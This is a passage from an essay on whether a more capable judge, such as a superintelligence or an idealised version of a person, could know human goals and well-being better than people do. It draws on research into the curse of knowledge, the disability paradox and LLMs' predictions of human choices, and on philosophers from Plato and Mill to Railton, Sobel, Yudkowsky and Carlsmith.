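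The size of the bias is uncertain. Many later studies tell participants a story in which a character has a false belief, for example about where an object is after someone has moved it. The participants know the truth and predict what the character will do. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven large experiments of this kind and estimated the effect at less than half the size reported in the original study. *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* found an effect of 0.33 or 0.46 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers treated the data, compared with 0.47 in the original. The effect was about the same size whether the character belonged to the participant's own group, another group or another species.

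None of these experiments tested judgments about goals, but the curse of knowledge could easily distort those too. Suppose the bystander has known for an hour that the glass contains bleach. If he forgets that the woman doesn't know this, he will conclude that she wants to drink bleach and that something is wrong with her goal, when she is only mistaken about what is in the glass.

### Lives that look worse from outside

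Healthy people tend to think life with a serious disability or chronic illness is poor, while many people who live such a life say it is good. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* calls this the disability paradox. The name goes back to a 1999 study by Albrecht and Devlieger, who interviewed 153 people with physical disabilities. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. An earlier study by the stroke paper's research team found that more than 70 per cent of stroke survivors rated their health as good or excellent, though most still had some disability.

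The healthy judges in these comparisons have abilities that the people they judge lack, such as walking, but they are not more intelligent, and they know less about what those people's lives are like. The comparison is still relevant because a superintelligence would also be judging the lives of beings who lacked many of its abilities.

One explanation is that the judges are mistaken. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes two errors they may make. The first is to concentrate on what a disability would change and overlook what would stay the same. A healthy person who imagines using a wheelchair may think mostly about stairs, but a wheelchair user spends much of the day thinking about work, lunch and her friends. The second error is to underestimate how far people adapt. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about who should rate the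 quality of life in different states of health, adds that an illness can make other troubles feel smaller. A woman with multiple sclerosis may find that minor frustrations upset her less than they used to, which a healthy person is unlikely to expect.

The two groups may also use the rating scale differently. A stroke survivor who rates her health at 7 out of 10 may be comparing herself with others her age. *Residual Cognitive Capacities* reports evidence that this happens, but also evidence that it can't be the main reason for the gap. *A Matter of Taste?* offers a more radical version of this explanation. It studied people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who were living with feeding tubes. When asked about their quality of life, they named the good things they still experienced. The study concludes that Albrecht and Devlieger were wrong to think that disabled people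 arrive at their ratings by weighing good things against bad ones. If so, a patient and a healthy observer are answering different questions, and can give very different ratings without disagreeing about any fact.

A third possibility is that disabled people's preferences have shrunk to fit their circumstances. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and the usual illustration is the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A judge who accepts this explanation can believe that a patient is sincerely satisfied and still deny that her satisfaction is evidence that her life is good.

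The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that disability does not by itself make a person worse off, replies that this reasoning is circular. People often adapt their preferences to their circumstances, usually without objection from anyone. We regard the adaptation as a distortion only when we already think that the person has settled for something worse. But her testimony was supposed to help answer whether disability is worse, so the judge can't dismiss it by assuming that disability is worse. The same objection would apply to a more capable judge of human lives. People can't see ultraviolet light, and most are content with the colours they have. A creature that could see it would have to show that people are missing something they have reason to want before it could dismiss their contentment as adaptive.

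Barnes's reply doesn't show that every satisfied person is right. A judge may have other evidence that someone is mistaken. For example, a prisoner may say he doesn't care about going outside, then weep with joy when somebody opens the door. The judge needs this kind of evidence about the particular person, because that person's circumstances alone are not enough.

Carers of people with dementia also tend to rate the person's quality of life lower than the person does, even though they know the person better than a stranger would. It is hard to say who is right, because dementia can make people less aware of their own difficulties, while an exhausted carer's rating may partly reflect her own distress. If someone has an intellectual disability so severe that she can't answer questions about her life, there is no self-report to compare with the carer's rating.

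Health services use such ratings to decide which treatments to pay for, so it matters whose ratings they use. If they use the public's low ratings, they place less value on extending disabled people's lives, as *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* points out. If they use patients' higher ratings, the disease looks less severe, so a drug that treats it seems to achieve less. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* objects to using them for this reason. Both objections come from people who want health services to do more for patients, but they disagree about which ratings are wrong. More accurate surveys would not end this disagreement, because it is partly about what makes a life go well.

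### Machines that expect people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict how people would choose between gambles, such as a certain $5 and an even chance of winning $10. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

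| Model | Correlation of its predictions with the expected-value rule | Correlation of its predictions with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule, so all five models overestimated how closely people would follow it. The larger Llama model predicted people's choices better than the smaller one. GPT-4o did about as well as the larger Llama, but its predictions were even more rational. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

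This standard of rationality is debatable. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 60 per cent chance of $10 gives up an expected dollar, but she may do so because she likes certainty or because she misunderstood the odds. A judge who expected her to gamble has overlooked a preference in the first case and a mistake in the second. The experiment shows that the models underestimated departures from this standard, but it can't separate preferences from mistakes.

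In another test, Liu and colleagues asked the models to infer preferences from choices. Someone picks one bag of sweets from several, and the model must decide how strongly the choice suggests she likes a particular sweet. For example, taking a bag with one blue sweet over a bag with a red and a green one suggests a stronger liking for blue than taking the blue sweet when nothing else is on offer. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and Liu and colleagues turned the answers into rankings. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

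This task comes closer to judging goals than any of the others so far, but the standard was what other people inferred, not what the chooser wanted. In the earlier experiment, people's ranking of the sweets correlated at 0.98 with that of a mathematical model in which choosers are nearly rational. People therefore seem to interpret each other's behaviour as more rational than it is, and the language models do the same. Someone who checks a model's account of a person's goals might find it convincing only because he makes the same mistake. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so the results don't show whether a person would do better than GPT-4o.

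A judge who underestimates how often people make mistakes will assume they wanted the results of some of those mistakes, as with the graduate student who missed her deadline.

### Do newer models predict people better?

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Later research is mixed on whether more capable models do better, and the results depend a lot on what the models have to predict.

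More capable models seem to be better at predicting how groups of people will answer. *SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets on moral dilemmas, economic games and psychological tests, and scores models on how well they predict the spread of a group's answers. The best model scored only 40.80 out of 100, but scores rose steadily with model size and had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. Giving a model more time to reason about each answer did not help.

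In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 small models trained with different amounts of computing power, then 35 others with up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most predictions of opinions and behaviour improved with scale. However, differences in general ability explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well models predicted survey answers from Canada, but only 6 per cent for Pakistan. The link between ability and accuracy tended to be weaker for regions whose cities appeared less often in a sample of the training text.

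Larger models were also little better at predicting some aspects of how people learn and take risks. Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale to improve performance on at least a third of the behavioural tasks, including ones that involve risk aversion. They retrained models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on records of human choices, but on four of the five tasks where scale had helped least, the largest models were still not significantly better than the smallest. Predicting how individual lives would turn out was also hard. Given Americans' answers to earlier surveys, the best model correctly predicted 65 per cent of their answers in 2019, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising this by five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power. They tested only models without the further training used to make chatbots, and caution that the results may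 not apply to the most advanced reasoning models.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-Nano imitated computer users better than the larger GPT-4.1, and that extended reasoning did not help GPT-5. It suggests that larger models may give answers that are too idealised or rational. For example, a larger model might imitate a user who never reuses a password, although real users often do.

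The errors do not always make people seem more rational than they are, though. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model trained to reason, were more cautious about lotteries than the people they were imitating, and o1-mini was closer to the human choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The models in this second study were answering for themselves, so the results show how they behave, not how well they judge people. But a model that imagined itself in a person's place would probably be more accurate about that person's preferences than about their mistaken beliefs.

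The most recent comparison, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026), includes some of the strongest current models. The models were given some of a person's questionnaire answers or writing and had to predict answers or traits that had been held back. Across 29 areas, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were right between 39 and 42 per cent of the time, and a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was right 38 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues then trained the small model further on a large collection of human answers, writing and experimental results. The resulting system, Chiron, was right 50 per cent of the time.

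The extra data about people therefore helped far more than the extra general ability of the larger models. Some of the gain probably came from practice on similar questionnaires, because in the four areas where Chiron had not trained to make such predictions, it scored 39 per cent, while the others scored between 31 and 37 per cent. It still led in all four areas.

Ye and colleagues also asked the models to rate people's personalities from their Reddit posts, and compared these ratings with the people's own. All the models rated people as more alike than they had rated themselves. The spread of the three leading models' ratings was only about 40 per cent of the spread in the self-ratings, compared with 52 per cent for the small model before its extra training. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable, which rewards typical answers. A judge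 with this fault could describe the average person well but misjudge what an unusual person wants.

### Imitating a weaker student

School and university exams provide a cleaner test, because researchers already know which questions thousands of students found hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed over 20 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They gave each model the correct answers and asked how difficult the questions were. In a separate test, they withheld the answers and told the models to answer as a weak, average or strong student would.

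The table shows the results for five of the models, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Correct answers, no role | Correct answers as a weak student | Correlation of its difficulty ratings with students' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43% | 43% | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72% | 73% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 91% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 91% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 0.34 |

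Very weak models judged difficulty very poorly, so some ability clearly helps. But GPT-5, which answered the most questions correctly, judged their difficulty less accurately than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The advanced models tended to overestimate the students by rating questions as too easy. In the medical exam, over 90 per cent of the models solved 70 per cent of the questions that students found hardest, so the models' own results were a poor guide to the students' difficulties.

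Telling a model to act as a weak student barely changed its score. Li and colleagues compare this with the curse of knowledge in people, because a model that can answer a question correctly can't easily answer as if it couldn't. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes a more encouraging earlier experiment, in which GPT-3.5 played students at five levels and generally answered more questions correctly as the level rose. This is a modest success, because a model can get the order of the levels right and still answer far too many questions correctly when playing the weakest student.

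Researchers have also tried using weaker models in place of weaker students. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions from a database course by seeing which models, of varying ability, got them wrong. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with the difficulty for real students. A weak model may fail a question for reasons that would never trouble a student, so a model and a student who do equally badly on an exam don't necessarily think alike.

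Li and colleagues got somewhat better results by averaging each model's difficulty ratings over the different roles. GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. They attribute this to random errors cancelling out rather than to the models having learned to imitate students. The advanced models also agreed with each other more than with the students' results, so someone who consulted several of them could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation. Li and colleagues gave the models no examples of real students' mistakes, which might have helped them as the human data helped Chiron.

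### The direction of error

Judges with an advantage most often seem to err by overestimating how similar the other agent is to them. They credit it with knowledge it doesn't have, expect it to reason better than it does, or imagine its life as it would feel to someone who had just lost an ability. The models that were too cautious about lotteries are an exception, and the disability studies fit the pattern only if the patients' own ratings are roughly right.

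If the pattern extends to goals, it would tend to make a judge too harsh. A judge who thinks that someone knew what she was doing will see her mistakes as deliberate, so he may conclude that she wanted the bad results. If he also imagines her life by thinking about what he would miss in it, he may undervalue the things she does want. A superintelligence that made both errors could conclude that an ordinary person has strange goals that lead to a poor life. This is an extrapolation, since no experiment has compared a judge's verdict on people's final goals with an independently established truth about those goals.

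No study has involved a judge as far above humans as a superintelligence would be. The informed students in the earnings experiment knew one additional number per company, and the language models were far better than many students at exams but could not reliably predict what people would choose. Extending either trend to a much greater gap would be risky. A superintelligence might find it even harder than GPT-5 to imagine not knowing an answer. It might also know about all these biases and collect enough data about people to correct them, as Ye and colleagues did on a small scale. But Chiron improved by training on people's actual answers, and nobody could give a superintelligence a similar set of correct answers about which human goals are defective.

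## Does knowing both kinds of life make the higher judge authoritative?

Healthy people who underrate life with a disability have usually never lived such a life. A judge who had lived both with and without the disability could compare the two from experience. Philosophers since Plato have appealed to such judges to settle which pleasures or lives are better. If they are right to do so, a superintelligence or an improved version of a person might have authority over ordinary people for the same reason. But it would have to know what their lives are like, and it is hard to see how anyone could fully know a very different life without becoming a different judge.

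### The philosopher and the pig

In Book IX of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates divides people into three kinds by whether they care most about wisdom, honour or money. Each claims that its own life is the most pleasant. The money-lover, for instance, thinks learning is worthless unless it pays. Socrates says that a good judge of this dispute needs experience, intelligence and skill in argument, and that the philosopher has the most of all three. The philosopher has enjoyed the things money buys since childhood, and people honour him, as they do anyone who achieves his aims. But a money-lover may never have enjoyed discovering a truth. Only the philosopher has experienced all three pleasures, so Socrates accepts his verdict that the pleasure of wisdom is the greatest.

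The philosopher may have less experience of the other kind of life than this suggests. He has eaten good dinners, but he hasn't spent forty years building up a shipping business. A merchant could fairly say that the philosopher knows as little about the pleasure of doing that as the merchant knows about geometry.

John Stuart Mill uses a similar test in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) to answer critics who said that a philosophy based on pleasure was fit only for pigs. He argues that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, and that people who know both kinds should judge between them. If all or almost all of them firmly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more valuable. He thinks such people would choose a life that uses their higher faculties even if it brought more discontent. Few of them, he says, would agree to become an animal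 in return for all of an animal's pleasures. If a fool or a pig disagrees, Mill says, it is because they "only know their own side of the question".

However, no human has been a pig. A woman can lie in warm mud and eat until she is full, but she experiences this with human senses and a human mind. If she prefers poetry, she is comparing it with a human's enjoyment of mud, which may be much weaker than a pig's. To enjoy the mud as a pig does, she would probably have to lose her interest in poetry, and then she couldn't compare the two. She knows more about the pig's pleasures than the pig knows about poetry, but Mill's test requires her to know both sides well.

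The test works better when one person can have both pleasures, such as reading and drinking. Even then, some people who know both choose the drink. Mill answers that they have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which he thinks is easily lost. This may be true of some of them. But if their choice is the only evidence of the loss, anyone who chooses the lower pleasure is disqualified as a competent judge, and the test can only favor the higher one. Barnes objected to the same kind of circular reasoning in arguments that dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive.

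A superintelligence that had read every diary and novel might still fail Mill's test if it had never been hungry or missed a friend. An improved version of a person would have a stronger claim to know both kinds of life, because it would remember having been that person.

### Asking a better version of oneself

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces a family of modern theories back to Mill's test. In these theories, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were better informed. They include ideal advisor theories, in which the authority is an imagined version of the person who is fully informed and rational.

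Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how philosophers arrived at the ideal advisor by correcting simpler views. The first is that whatever a person desires is good for her, but she may desire a drug without knowing what it will do to her over the years. The second is that something is good for her if she would desire it once she had full information. But she might still misunderstand the information, and no description of a film can tell her exactly how watching it would affect her. So the theory has to make her more intelligent and give her experience of every life open to her. Her informed self may then want very different things. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and would like to tackle a difficult problem, but that hardly makes the problem good for the labourer.

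Peter Railton (1986) avoided this difficulty by defining a person's good, in a passage Shemmer quotes, as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The labourer's informed self may want a theorem for himself but want the labourer to go fishing. The definition also works for a woman who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Her informed self already knows the time and so has no wish to look it up, but would still want her to do so.

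Railton's account improves on Mill's because his advisor has to consider what would suit someone who can't share the advisor's tastes. Mill's judge decides only which of two pleasures she prefers, even if her preference reflects abilities that others lack. For example, a pig that gained the ability to enjoy poetry might prefer poetry for itself but still recommend mud to its former self.

Sobel discusses a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why a theory that bases people's good on their desires should idealise those desires at all. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time and the watch may be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery would not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, Enoch thinks the natural reason to improve a person's information is that there are facts about her good that don't depend on what she wants. Sobel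 answers that the purpose of better information is to show her accurately what she is choosing between. It makes sense for someone trying to find his favourite ice cream to clean his palate between flavours, even if no flavour is objectively the best. Sobel's answer gives a reason to make the advisor know more about each option, but does less to justify making it calmer or kinder than the person it advises.

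In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed using a similar idea to choose the goals of a superintelligent AI, and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that these improved people shared.

Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that programmers could at least approximate. He points out that telling a chess program to make good moves is useless, but that it helps to define a won position and have the program search for moves that lead to one. The AI would start with a model of how a person makes decisions, then correct the modeled person's beliefs while keeping their values, as the bystander did for the woman with the bleach. It could also let the modeled person think for longer and understand themselves better.

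Yudkowsky's procedure can tolerate more error than Railton's definition. A single case in which an ideal advisor would clearly give bad advice counts against Railton's definition, whereas Yudkowsky needs only an estimate of people's values good enough to give a superintelligence acceptable goals. But his procedure depends on separating a person's values from her beliefs and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her behaviour alone can't determine how to do this.

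### Can one advisor know every life?

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raised four objections to ideal advisors, all of which could also affect Yudkowsky's proposal. One is that a person has too many advisors. Her outlook changes with age, so the ideal version of her at 20 may disagree with the ideal version at 60, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes an especially awkward case, in which a person knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

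One answer adapts Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. A computer would model many versions of the person, who would bargain with each other and vote on her choices. Yudkowsky calls this the best model so far. Its decisions would depend on which versions were included and how they voted. For example, if most of the lives open to her would drive her mad, a random selection would put mad versions in the majority. The members might also act in their own interest, perhaps by urging her to become as much like them as possible.

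Sobel also argues that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) mentions the choice between a religious life and a secular one. If an advisor spent fifty years as a nun and then tried a secular life, she would experience it as a former nun. To avoid this bias, she would have to forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end.

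Sobel doubts that the forgetting would help. Remembering faith while also remembering fifty years without it is very different from having faith, so the advisor might still misjudge the religious life. Sobel also worries that the process might drive the advisor insane. We could require the advisor to stay sane, but perhaps nobody who could stay sane through this would be enough like the original person to speak for her. In a parliament, each member could live just one life and never have to forget anything. But then no member would know both kinds of life, and that knowledge was the reason for consulting such judges.

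Rosati goes further and argues that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, so an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is very hard to imagine. He adds that her argument applies to advisors who know everything about a person's options, but not to advisors who know only as much as that person is capable of knowing.

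*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) starts from cases like the glass of bleach, in which information clearly improves what a person wants. But Loeb points out that learning enough about all the options could take lifetimes, and that a person's judgments might keep changing as she learned more. If we limited the information to the science of her own day, her good would depend implausibly on when she was born. An advisor with a far more powerful mind could learn everything quickly, but would be much less like her.

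Many comparisons don't require experience of both options. Anyone can tell that a day with a good book is better than a day under attack from baboons. Experience matters more when two lives are good in very different ways, and a perfected advisor would have to compare its own life with a very different one.

### Better off dead

Sobel's remaining objection is that the perfected self might decide that its ordinary self would be better off dead. Suppose a mathematician imagines surviving an accident with severe brain damage. She may feel that she would rather die, largely because she would lose so much. Her horror is poor evidence of how the life would feel to someone who had adapted to it. A perfected self might look at an ordinary person in the same way. Because it is used to flawless memory and deep understanding, it might find it unbearable to imagine being someone who forgets names, misreads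 her friends and worries about money, even though that person is enjoying her life.

Advice to die can be right, because death can be better for someone than a life of constant agony. But here the advice would depend on how far the ordinary life falls short of the advisor's own, rather than on how good the ordinary life is. Under Railton's definition, death would be good for a person if their perfected self wanted their ordinary self to die. A superintelligence might reach a similar verdict if it saw human pleasures as people see the rat's lever.

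Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives a less extreme example of how a person's position can change her verdict. Jackie believes that she is happily married, but her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly this situation, thinks the woman's life is pitiable, and says that her own life would not be worth living if this happened to her. That afternoon she discovers the truth. She might now judge that her life isn't pitiable, because she still has friendships, pleasures and projects that she used to undervalue. Campbell asks whether her verdict on the film was impartial or merely cold, and whether her new verdict shows greater sensitivity or is a defence against pain. Jackie has now experienced both the happy marriage and its collapse, but we can't determine from this which verdict to believe.

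Yudkowsky suspects that a perfected self that recommended death would be measuring losses from its own position. People often judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose a perfected life is worth 1,000, an ordinary life 50, and death 0. To the perfected self, becoming ordinary would be a loss of 950, which would feel like −1,900 if losses are felt twice as strongly as gains, so the ordinary life would look terrible even though it is worth more than death.

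With the same numbers, dislike of losses alone would not produce the verdict. The perfected self would count death as a loss of 1,000, or −2,000 after doubling, so it should still prefer the ordinary life. It would recommend death only if it measured the ordinary life from its own position and death from zero. A judge could correct this inconsistency without a new theory of what makes life good.

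Yudkowsky proposes correcting for this shift in perspective in advance. Judgments that change with a person's position are inconsistent, and experimenters can use them to get people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. So any procedure for working out what a person wants would have to replace these judgments with a single scale for outcomes. It would also give the improved self an accurate model of how the original person experiences her life. The improved self could then see that the original person would be delighted to go from 50 to 100, however small the change looked from 1,000.

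This reply works against the bias, but it doesn't settle where zero is. Two advisors could agree that a life worth 100 is better than one worth 50 but disagree about whether the second is better than no life. Anti-natalists, for example, think that no human life is worth starting. An accurate model of the woman would show the advisor that she is glad to be alive, but the advisor would still have to decide how much her gladness counts.

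It also seems odd that an advisor who found ordinary life so poor would recommend ending it rather than improving it. A man who has learned to read may want to teach illiterate people, but he doesn't want them dead. If a process could turn a person into the perfected self to ask for its advice, that process should also be able to improve the real person. This is a good reply if the process exists. But Railton's advisor is imaginary, and an AI might predict roughly what an improved person would say without being able to turn anyone into one. The advisor would then have to choose between ordinary life and death. The person might also refuse to become so different, and the reply includes no reason for her to agree.

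Another possible safeguard is to require the advisor to be benevolent. Shemmer objects that this would make Railton's definition circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for her, which is what the definition is meant to explain. The fact that the advisor used to be her doesn't guarantee that it is on her side either. Shemmer says that if it wanted leisure for itself and hard work for her, we should conclude that it had a perverse desire to see her suffer, not that hard work was good for her.

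Shemmer proposes instead that the advisor should give only advice that it could justify, at least in principle, to someone the person has good reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, though the information doesn't require it, and wants his ordinary self to convert too. If the ordinary self has no reason to convert, the informed self can't justify that advice to him. An advisor who told a person to die because it couldn't bear to be that person probably couldn't justify its advice either. However, Shemmer argues that even this version of the theory doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

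### Does the changed self still speak for the original?

Rosati also doubts that an ideal advisor would have authority over the person it advises. Norlin illustrates her argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. The woman's advisor needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. But if the woman has none, the advisor's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would want her to. Shemmer quotes Rosati's remark that the person may say the advisor, her informed self, is "not really her". Rosati allows that the informed self could still have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person want better information.

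Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a woman may treasure a photograph of her dead brother because she is afraid of forgetting his face. An advisor with a perfect memory has no such fear. It could learn about her fear and even advise her to keep the photograph, but it might not value the photograph as much as she does.

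Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the blunt friend wishes she were more considerate, an empathetic advisor's criticism is internal because it appeals to that wish, even though the friend lacks empathy now. This response doesn't help if she has no such wish, because the advisor is then applying its own standard.

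Experience can also corrupt a judge. Yudkowsky imagines a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks taking it is an excellent idea. The addict has known life with and without heroin, so he seems to meet Mill's condition. Yudkowsky doesn't regard the addict's opinion as a reason to take the drug, and would rather judge the addict's life by his own present values than let the addict judge it. Robinson and Berridge's research supports this caution, since an addict's urge to take a drug can grow while his enjoyment of it declines.

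Someone who judges by present values can still approve of some new pleasures. Sobel mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Yudkowsky's present values include some concern for his later desires, so he could approve of the pineapple. A harder case is a man who has no interest in children but would love a daughter more than anything else if he had one. If he ignores values he would acquire only through experience, he may miss something that matters enormously, but if he accepts all of them, he also has to accept the addict's love of heroin. He needs some way to tell insight from damage, and having known both kinds of life is not enough, because the father and the addict can both say they have.

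### The authority of an idealised self

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that idealised selves have only as much authority as a person chooses to give them. His best guess had been that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealisation, but he came to doubt that any one process could have a special claim to be right.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, made of tiny mirror-like machines that reflect light in enormously complex patterns. It can explain their appeal only as a bit like happiness, and it thinks the machines are probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and the giant version warns him that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. If he went through the same changes,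 he would agree. But people could also change what he values by rewiring his brain, so his agreement after the changes would not show that the warning is right.

Carlsmith therefore looks for a way to distinguish good idealisation from mere change. Full information seems the most promising criterion, but it doesn't determine which of two conflicting final goals a person should give up. She might also reach different values depending on the order in which she learned things. Carlsmith asks if someone deciding whether to put down her dog should consult a version of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain. This seems strange, and he asks what would make humans different.

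The person could choose the idealisation process herself, but she may be undecided about that too. If her present choice determines which process is right, she can't choose wrongly, even if she picks one that would leave her permanently deceived. Asking which process she would choose after idealisation doesn't help, because almost any process can produce a person who approves of it. Carlsmith points out that if someone brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips, they could probably make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

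Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are possible advisors, and that the person must choose which to listen to. A friend of his was upset that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith says that the friend can reject this self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to.

This conclusion doesn't affect the example of the glass of bleach, since a person who wants water can still be wrong about which glass contains it. Carlsmith also accepts that if nearly all his plausible idealised selves rejected something, such as torturing cats, it would be a mistake for him too, even if they disagreed about much else. His argument depends on there being no independent facts about value. If there were such facts, an idealised self could have authority because it judged them reliably,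 though we would still need a reason to think it did.

The best answer to Carlsmith came in a reader's comment on the essay. The reader agreed that idealisation can't define what is good, but thought a person could still find an improved self worth trusting by moving towards it in small steps, with each version approving the next. The first step might only free her from some urgent danger, so that she had time to think. This slightly wiser version of her would then decide what to change next. Carlsmith called this a reasonable kind of idealisation to defer to.

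This method can distinguish some of the cases Mill's test can't. A sober man who understands addiction would refuse the first step towards it, so his judgment as an addict would never count. The man with no interest in children might agree to spend an afternoon with his niece, and later decide he liked what this brought out in him. Carlsmith might never approve the steps that lead to a world of tiny mirrors, or he might find at each step that he understood its appeal a little better. Either way, his judgment would depend on more than a prediction that he would eventually agree.

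The reader admitted that every step involves a value judgment, because even a mild improvement can favour one of a person's conflicting desires over another. The method also becomes less useful once she has dealt with the most obvious problems and faces hard questions about which kind of improvement is best. Small risks also add up. If each of fifty steps has an independent 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that they all go right is only about 8 per cent.

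Carlsmith describes a similar loss of confidence. He would readily trust a version of himself who had seen far more of the world but was not much more intelligent, and would trust its successors less as they became harder to understand. By this standard, a woman has good reason to listen if a slightly wiser version of herself says that her job is making her miserable, but much less if a version she can't understand says that she would be better off dead.

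## Does greater intelligence bring better values?

If greater intelligence usually led to better values, a woman might trust a far more intelligent judge even when she couldn't follow its reasons. Sometimes a judge has to criticise her goal by an outside standard, as the bystander does if the woman knows that the glass contains bleach. That criticism carries weight only if the judge's values are better than hers, not just different.

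A smarter judge's verdict is evidence about value only if questions about value have correct answers, intelligence helps the judge find them, and the judge reports what it finds. People trust a geologist about where to drill because there is oil to find, her training helps her locate it, and she has no reason to mislead them. If any of these were false, her confidence would give them no reason to drill where she recommends.

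### Is there anything to be right about?

In *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Tim Mulgan traces the dispute to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans think beliefs should fit the world, but desires can't be rationally criticized. If the world doesn't match someone's desire, she should change the world. Kantians think some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so rational beings who learned enough would eventually want the same things. A commenter objects that this misdescribes Kant, whose basic principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If the commenter is right, rational agents could all accept the principle and still want very different things.

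Mulgan suggests one way the values of rational agents might converge. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps it pursue any goal. A superintelligence trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might lead it to abandon its earlier aims. Mulgan says only that people can't rule this out until they understand the universe themselves. Even if a superintelligence discovered such a purpose, the purpose would need some authority over what agents should want. People know what their desires evolved to do, but mostly don't treat this as a reason to want something else.

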